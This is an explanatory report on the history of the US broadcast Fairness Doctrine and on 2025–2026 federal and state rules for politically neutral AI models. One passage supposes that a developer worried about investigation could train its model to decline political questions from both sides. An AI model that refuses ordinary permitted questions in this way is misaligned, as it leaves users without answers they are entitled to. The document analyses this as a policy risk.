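In 1963 President Kennedy wanted the Senate to approve a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and conservative radio commentators were attacking it. A citizens' committee that the Democrats had set up and funded demanded free time to reply whenever a station broadcast one of these attacks. The Democratic National Committee then extended the effort to the 1964 election, in which Lyndon Johnson faced the conservative Barry Goldwater. It paid people to monitor broadcasts and handed out a kit on how to demand time.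 *Chilling the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) reports that 1,035 letters to stations won 1,678 hours of free airtime.

Their account comes mostly from a book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, who quoted the organisers. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Martin Firestone, a lawyer who had worked for the FCC, told the DNC this might work because small stations carried the programmes for the cash the speakers paid, and would start dropping them if each one also brought demands for free time.

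The *Red Lion* case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine, grew out of this campaign. The DNC had ordered 50,000 copies of Fred Cook's book on Goldwater in advance to make sure it was published. When the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Cook on the air, the DNC's monitors told Cook and helped with the complaints. The justices did not know this when they called the danger of self-censorship speculative. Most stations that had carried Hargis's commentary later dropped it.

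The campaign is well documented, since the people who ran it described it themselves, but its effects are less certain. The treaty passed by far more than the necessary two-thirds and Johnson won by a landslide, so the letters probably changed neither result. The historian Paul Matzko has also described tax audits of right-wing groups under Kennedy, so the doctrine was not the only pressure on them. When a station broadcast a reply, its listeners heard a view they might otherwise have missed, which was the purpose of the rule, whatever the complainant's motive. Debate suffered when a station dropped the original programme instead.

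### The Nixon White House and the networks

In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, counted 21 occasions in 30 days on which the president had asked for action against news coverage he thought unfair. In a memo that the FCC cited in its 1985 report, Magruder compared these scattered protests to a shotgun and recommended a rifle. His suggestions included official monitoring of broadcasts through the FCC.

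Another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the three networks in September 1970, and for more than two years he phoned the chairman or president of CBS about once a month. At a meeting in 1971, Colson joked that CBS might at least agree to an "occasional fairness doctrine". In 1973 CBS announced that it would stop broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Its chairman, William Paley, denied giving in to pressure. The network resumed the analysis months later, after a memo about a White House meeting leaked.

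The president's party also won a fairness ruling. After Nixon gave five televised speeches on Vietnam, CBS offered the Democratic National Committee time to respond. The Republican National Committee objected that the Democrats had strayed beyond Vietnam and demanded time for a rebuttal. The FCC agreed, but the D.C. Circuit overturned its decision.

The Washington Post Company needed no licence for its newspaper, but it did for its television stations. In 1972, while the newspaper was investigating the Watergate scandal, Nixon told an aide that the company would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing those licences. Allies of the administration challenged the licences of its two Florida stations three times. The company kept both licences, at considerable expense. These were competing applications and renewal challenges, so abolishing the Fairness Doctrine alone would not have prevented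 them.

Scholars dispute whether the FCC itself favoured the party in power. Magarian, in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, notes that even the doctrine's opponents tended to accept that the agency enforced it without overt political bias. The legal scholar Lucas Powe disagreed, asserting that its decisions typically favoured the party with the most commissioners. Edwin Baker, another legal scholar, thought enforcement reflected a centrist and often pro-government idea of balance. The doctrine could have been useful to incumbents even if Powe and Baker were wrong, because most of the pressure in both campaigns came from letters, telephone calls and legal costs, before any commissioner had voted.

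Local politicians used the Fairness Doctrine too. In 1981 Henry Maier, the mayor of Milwaukee, filed a complaint about a station's editorials criticising him and other city officials. The FCC rejected the complaint and a federal court agreed, but the case took three years. Before it was over, the station had spent more than $17,000 on lawyers and over two months of staff time.

### Conservatives who wanted to keep the rule

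The doctrine had supporters in both parties. Phyllis Schlafly, the conservative activist who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, testified for it at the FCC in the 1980s because she thought network news was biased against President Reagan and saw the rule as a small restraint on it. The gun lobby and the oil company Mobil also wanted to keep the doctrine. When the FCC abolished it, the protesters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan.

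In 1964 the FCC delayed renewing the licence of WRAL, a North Carolina station, while it looked into whether the station was complying with the doctrine. Jesse Helms, WRAL's vice-president, delivered its editorials, which took conservative positions on many national and regional controversies. He later became a Republican senator and a long-standing advocate of the doctrine.

Schlafly and Buchanan thought the networks were against them, and liberals later thought the same of talk radio. By 2007, most calls to revive the doctrine came from Democrats, and most of the opposition came from Republicans. Support for the doctrine seems to have depended partly on whose opponents dominated broadcasting at the time.

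### The FCC's case that the rule discouraged coverage

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues. A station could easily satisfy the duty to cover public issues, but every controversial programme it added could oblige it to air the other side. The safest course was therefore to broadcast only as much controversial programming as the duty required.

Even a station that won could spend a lot of money and time defending itself. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC took 20 months to clear the station. KREM-TV spent at least $20,000 on lawyers, about 12% of the average annual profit of the city's three television stations, and its managers and news staff spent 481 hours on the case.

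Broadcasters also gave examples of programmes they had dropped or refused. A California radio station cancelled a series on religious cults, a Pennsylvania station cancelled one on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith, and a station owned by the Meredith Corporation turned down a paid programme about the nuclear arms race. The broadcasters' trade association supplied 45 examples. Dan Rather of CBS recalled that journalists at a Houston radio station worried about the FCC, while their colleagues at the newspaper that owned it did not.

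Critics called this testimony self-serving, since nearly all the broadcasters who gave it wanted the rule abolished. The FCC answered that journalists who admit to avoiding controversy embarrass themselves and may invite trouble from their regulator. The FCC's point is fair for named witnesses, but some of the examples were anonymous.

Better evidence came from people who wanted to keep the doctrine. The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass manufacturers told the FCC that stations had refused their advertisements on ballot measures for fear of having to give opponents free time. The Public Media Center, which helped activists file fairness complaints, described the same effect from the activists' side. Supporters of a bottle deposit in California wrote to all 500 of the state's stations, asking for two free advertisements for every one the drinks industry bought and urging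 them not to sell the industry any time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold it any.

These witnesses were mostly describing advertisements, where the cost of balance is easy to calculate. If a station sells 30 seconds for $100 and has to give the other side 30 seconds free, it earns $100 from a minute that could have brought in $200. News programmes could often meet the obligation in their ordinary coverage. The evidence that the doctrine discouraged speech is therefore strong for political advertising but weaker for news.

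The FCC also couldn't work out the doctrine's net effect, because in 1985 it had many examples of programmes lost to the doctrine but no count of those that stations broadcast because of it. In 1967, for example, the agency upheld a complaint that cigarette commercials gave only one side of the debate about smoking, when tobacco companies were among broadcasting's biggest advertisers. The FCC admitted in 1985 that it had never tested its earlier belief that the doctrine increased coverage.

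### Repeal, and the survey behind it

Congress tried to save the doctrine by writing it into law in 1987. The bill passed the House 302 to 102 and the Senate 59 to 31, according to *Restoring Historical Understandings of the "Public Interest" Standard of American Broadcasting* (Lefevre-Gonzalez, 2013), but President Reagan vetoed it. The FCC abolished the doctrine that August, on the grounds that it violated the First Amendment and did not serve the public. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on the second ground without ruling on the first.

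The personal attack rule remained, as did a rule requiring stations that endorsed a candidate to offer the other candidates time to respond. In the 1998 *Joint Statement of Commissioner Susan Ness and Commissioner Gloria Tristani*, the two FCC commissioners explained why they had voted to keep both rules. They dismissed the broadcasters' main evidence, from 1982, as "a biased survey".

Broadcasting groups had sent the questionnaire to 8,810 commercial stations, and 43.1% replied. Of the stations that replied, only 3.1% endorsed candidates, but 35% said they would if the endorsement rule were repealed. According to the questionnaire, stations' answers would help with "the first step toward full First Amendment rights for broadcasters". Ness and Tristani objected that this wording encouraged hostile answers, and that stations that disliked the rule may have been more likely to reply.

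Both objections are sound, but the result still has some value. Even if every station that ignored the survey was content with the rule, the 35% of respondents who said they would endorse candidates without it would make up about 15% of all stations, given the 43.1% response rate. The greater weakness is that stations were predicting their own behavior and could say yes without having to act on it. The FCC's 1985 report appears to have used the same survey when it blamed the doctrine for the fact that only 45% of responding stations had broadcast editorials in the previous two years.

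Evidence from after the repeal counts against that explanation. Ness and Tristani cite a study which found that more than half of television stations broadcast editorials through the 1970s, when the doctrine was in force. By 1998, eleven years after its repeal, fewer than 10% of network affiliates in the 50 largest markets did. Possible reasons included tight budgets and the fear of annoying viewers. A rule still applied to editorials endorsing candidates, but editorials on other issues did not recover even though they were no longer subject to one.

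In 2000 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to abolish the two remaining rules, because the agency had never properly justified keeping them without the doctrine. The doctrine stayed in the printed regulations until 2011, when a chairman appointed by President Obama removed it.

### Talk radio after 1987

Hazlett and Sosa looked for the doctrine's effect in what radio stations broadcast. They used an industry yearbook that lists each station's main formats, those that fill more than 20 hours a week, and classified news, talk and public affairs as informational.

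| Share of formats | 1975 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, AM | 4.3% | 6.7% | 27.6% |
| Information, FM | 4.6% | – | 7.4% |
| Music, AM | 90.8% | – | 51.7% |
| Music, FM | 89.8% | – | 79.6% |

Information programming's share of AM radio rose by about 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before repeal and 20.9 in the eight years after it. Hazlett and Sosa found a statistically significant change in AM radio after 1987. They found little effect from a 1981 reform, when the FCC dropped a guideline that AM stations give at least 8% of their time to non-entertainment programmes.

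They oppose content rules, and the libertarian Cato Institute published the paper, but anyone can check the yearbook. The cause of the rise is harder to settle, because AM radio was changing for other reasons. FM sounds better, so music and its listeners had been moving there, and by 1979 FM had the larger audience. AM stations needed programming that did not depend on sound quality. Formats that had little to do with the Fairness Doctrine also grew on AM. Between 1975 and 1995, Spanish-language formats rose from 62 to 286 and sports formats from none to 325.

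The loss of music alone cannot easily explain the timing, since information barely grew on AM in the eight years after FM overtook it. Repeal can't explain everything either, because the doctrine ended on FM at the same time and information there gained less than three points in twenty years. Hazlett and Sosa combine the two explanations, arguing that repeal allowed AM stations to use their advantage in talk. That fits the figures, but so does the arrival of national talk shows. Satellites had made it cheap to send one show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's programme went national in 1988. Because repeal and national talk shows arrived a year apart, nationwide data can't separate their effects.

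Some of the growth may also be due to relabelling. The yearbook introduced "news/talk" as a category in 1990, and by 1995 it had 854 entries. Over the same twenty years, "middle of the road", a format that often mixed music with news and conversation, fell from 1,404 entries to 333.

Even if repeal caused the whole increase, the figures measure the amount of talk, not how many views it included. Three hours from a single conservative host count the same as three hours of debate. Repeal could have given listeners much more political discussion but less balance, in which case both sides of the argument about the doctrine would be partly right.

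### The FCC's actions in 2025 and 2026

The FCC still has other powers over political broadcasting, including the equal-time rule for candidates and a policy against deliberately distorting the news. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it dismissed three complaints against local ABC, CBS and NBC stations and a petition against a Fox station. Six days later, under Brendan Carr, President Trump's new chairman, it revived the three complaints but not the Fox petition. It said in its orders that it had dismissed the complaints prematurely.

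The CBS complaint concerned a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. CBS had broadcast different parts of one answer on two programmes. The FCC obtained the full transcript and footage, published them and asked for public comment. Meanwhile, CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent for its sale to Skydance because the deal included station licences. The FCC approved the sale in July 2025 without having ruled that CBS had distorted anything. Before the approval, Skydance had promised in writing to offer a range of political viewpoints and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias.

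In January 2026 the FCC's staff warned television talk shows not to assume that their interviews with candidates were exempt from the equal-time rule. The next month Stephen Colbert interviewed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, and the interview appeared on YouTube instead of CBS. Colbert said the network's lawyers had forbidden the broadcast. CBS said they had only advised that airing the interview could entitle Talarico's rivals to equal time. One of those rivals was also a Democrat, so the rule didn't favour Republicans, but the programme's viewers still saw less of an opposition candidate.

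### Which lessons apply to AI models

A vague standard gives discretion to whoever applies it. The clearest evidence is from January 2025, when the FCC reached opposite decisions on the same complaints within a week, after a change of chairman. Few people accused the agency of overt bias in its earlier rulings, though, so the discretion may matter most in deciding which inquiries to open. An official judging whether a chatbot was "neutral" would have at least as much freedom, because a model gives millions of different answers and the official could choose which ones to examine. Written criteria and a published set of prompts would reduce that freedom.

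Complaints about AI models will also reflect the motives of the people who make them. The DNC's letters came from a campaign to silence hostile stations, and the mayor of Milwaukee was complaining about criticism. A count of complaints can show who is organised, but not which way a broadcaster or a model leans. A complaint is still useful if it points to an answer that a tester can reproduce with the political sides swapped.

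The power of a costly inquiry depends more on licences. For example, the company that owned the Washington Post also owned television stations, and Nixon's allies went after the stations. Skydance and Paramount also needed an approval that only the FCC could give. An AI developer does not broadcast on a scarce frequency, so the Supreme Court's main reason for allowing the Fairness Doctrine does not apply to it. But a government can put pressure on any company that needs something from it, such as a contract or permission to merge, and federal purchasing rules for AI now use contracts in this way.

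A duty to include opposing views would also be much less of a burden for a language model than for a radio station. A station has 24 hours a day, and every free reply takes time it could have sold, while a model can add a paragraph on the other side for almost nothing. But there is still a temptation to avoid the subject. Many California stations dealt with the bottle campaign by selling advertisements to neither side. A developer worried about an investigation could likewise train its model to decline political questions from both sides, and a test of equal treatment alone would not penalise this.

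Justice William Douglas feared that the doctrine would reduce broadcasters to "echoes of the dominant political voice that emerges after every election", but the networks covered Watergate and Vietnam critically while it was in force. His worry is more realistic for an AI company with one important regulator and a product it can retrain in weeks. Such a company can change how its model answers every user by editing a system prompt, whereas a network that wanted to please a new administration had to persuade or replace hundreds of journalists.

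## Government rules that define neutral AI

Since July 2025, the US government has made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. The rules don't cover what companies offer the public. President Trump issued an order, the White House budget office turned it into guidance, and individual agencies then wrote their own contract terms. The definition of neutrality changed during this process.

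### The order of July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
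- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

The order defines diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to include discrimination, distorting facts about race or sex, and the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Trump gave three examples of faulty models. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. The third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two are failures by almost any standard,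 since one misrepresented history and the other treated matched requests unequally. But all three are faults that conservatives complain about, and the order names no right-wing dogma.

The neutrality principle combines two of the standards that Patten separated. Being a "neutral" tool is about how a model treats each side, while the ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments is about the developer's intent. A model that picked up a slant from its training data, against its developer's wishes, would satisfy the ban but might still not be neutral. The ban also has an exception for visible judgments. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, so a company could arguably keep a slanted instruction if it showed the prompt to the buyer.

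Trump left the judgment to each agency head and specified no measure. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks the rules and the vendor hasn't fixed the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays for removing the model. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

### Evidence without a pass mark

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). The memorandum restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

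Agencies must now ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can buy a model with only these materials, without seeing any measure of its slant. It can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as OMB's example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". It can ask, too, whether the developer trained the model abroad or changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules.

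OMB did not say what result would be good enough. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% to 97%. One agency could accept a model that scored 66% while another rejected it, and a third might never ask for the score.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memorandum provides no separate appeal of the agency's finding that a violation occurred. As in other federal contract disputes, contractors can challenge the agency's final decision before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A judge might then have to decide, without an agreed test, whether a model was neutral.

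M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends, unless OMB's director extends it. But the order has no expiry date, and agencies' own contract terms can outlast the memorandum.

### The Energy Department's definition

In May 2026, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to add a neutrality clause to new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The clause, attached to *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026), defines neutrality much more specifically than the order does. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", though users can still ask for a one-sided essay. This definition mainly concerns how a system treats different political sides, and it protects the left and the right equally.

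Contractors test their own systems, using prompt pairs "where feasible", and normally check once a year that the systems still comply. The clause doesn't make clear who writes the tests, since it describes them as "Contractor provided", "government approved" and "Government-defined". If the department "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. After that it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or end the contract. The clause doesn't name anyone outside the department to review the department's decisions.

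Taken literally, "any viewpoint" includes false ones, so a model that tells a user vaccines don't cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. The truth-seeking principle presumably takes priority here, but the clause doesn't rank the two principles, so officials would have to decide which questions are settled. Because the check is annual, an unchanged model could also pass in one year and fail in another if new officials had approved different tests.

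### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms can affect many purchases. It published drafts of a proposed AI clause in March and June 2026. The June draft was stricter on unbiased AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that argued that companies running other developers' models cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other developers' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

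The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model that answers factual questions, prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them.

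GSA also kept broad powers to judge models itself. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance issues. An official who dislikes a model's politics could suspend it without showing that it was biased, and the contractor would have no finding of bias to dispute. The clause is more lenient than the executive order on the cost of removing a model, capping the contractor's liability at 25% of the affected purchase order, or $500,000 on a $2 million purchase.

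A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model's output more biased. This rule is hard to apply without a stated reference point, because the same update can move a model closer to one reference point and further from another.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording may change again.

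### The Pentagon's templates

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes the Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026. In a memo, John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, told the armed services and defence agencies that complying with the White House's directives is mandatory. They received three templates, one for choosing what information to demand, one for inviting bids and one for the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk.

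The officials buying a model decide how much evidence of neutrality they need, so the army and the navy could buy the same model on different terms. The evidence is mostly the vendor's own documents. OMB's requirements don't apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there too.

### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

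Two weeks before Trump signed his order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to use consumer protection law against chatbots. On 9 July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey considered this factually wrong because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states.

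Bailey argued that companies that advertise their chatbots as neutral may be deceiving consumers if the answers are biased. He demanded that they explain whether they train their systems to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs.

The thin evidence came from MRC Free Speech America, which had tried the prompt on six chatbots, including Grok and DeepSeek. American Thinker's *'Show us the code'* (2025) reports that most of them ranked Trump last and one refused to answer. A ranking has to put someone last, so a chatbot can avoid taking a position only by declining to rank or by explaining how the order depends on the criteria. Bailey used his own view of the president's record as the reference point. An attorney general from the other party could use a similar law against a chatbot that ranked a Democrat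 last.

Two legal scholars told the technology newsletter Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said a state can't threaten a consumer protection case to make companies change how their products rank a president. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* against a New York regulator who had pressured insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association. Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that this protection does little if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. Internal emails could also embarrass a company even if the state never went to court.

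Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the letters as the only step so far, with the status "under deliberation", in its entry *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*. Catherine Hanaway has since succeeded Bailey as attorney general.

### China's stated reference point

China's government openly chooses the values that AI models must follow. Rules its regulators issued in 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The Communist Party listed twelve such values in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. A national standard for these services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025),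 took effect in November 2025.

A Chinese developer doesn't have to be neutral between the Communist Party and its critics, and knows that the party's values will decide whether a model complies. China has no competitive national elections that could change this reference point, but the party can change it by reinterpreting broad words like "harmony".

The American rules are much narrower. A company can turn down federal contracts and sell a model with any slant it likes, and the Department of Energy's clause would protect critics of the government as well as its supporters. But in both countries, the people in office decide what some very general terms mean.

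### The case for the American rules

A government has to choose which AI models to buy, and it is reasonable for it to want neutral ones. If an agency uses a chatbot to explain benefits, people of every party pay for it and rely on it, so its answers should not include political advocacy. Trump's order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market.

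OMB's choice to ask for evidence is a strength, because an official score would require someone in the government to set the political midpoint, and each new administration would then have an obvious number to change. OMB instead lets vendors use their own methods. The one political test it mentions, prompt pairs, would reveal a slant to the right as readily as one to the left.

Rules for federal purchases may still affect the models sold to the public. Developers can give an agency its own system prompt, and OMB lists this kind of control among the things agencies may ask about. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal work may find it easier to train a single model that no official is likely to object to and offer it to everyone.

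### The case against them

Critics object first to the one-sided examples. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's approach as the inverse of President Biden's, which emphasised protection from unlawful discrimination. It also asks what being free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. A model that accurately summarises research on unconscious bias in hiring has, in some sense, incorporated one of the concepts on the order's list. OMB and the Energy Department left the examples out of their definitions, but an official unsure what counts as "ideological" can still find them in the order.

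The other objection is that whoever governs next inherits all this discretion. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". If someone asks an agency's chatbot why floods have become more common in their town, one administration's officials might call a sentence on climate change unsolicited ideological content, while another's might call leaving it out a failure of scientific accuracy. An unchanged model would then break the rules under one of the two administrations, whether or not it included the sentence.

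Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret GSA's final clause broadly, but that the clause offers less opportunity for abuse than the drafts did because it is so pared back. That seems right about the promises contractors must make. The government's powers to add "other factors" and to suspend a model at any time are harder to defend, because neither depends on those promises.

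Agencies could give up some of this discretion and still require neutrality. A contract could set the test and the pass mark at signing and keep both fixed until it ends. An outside tester could keep some of the prompts secret so that the developer couldn't simply train for them. A new administration could set a different standard for its own purchases, but models the government had already bought would still be judged by the standard in their contracts.
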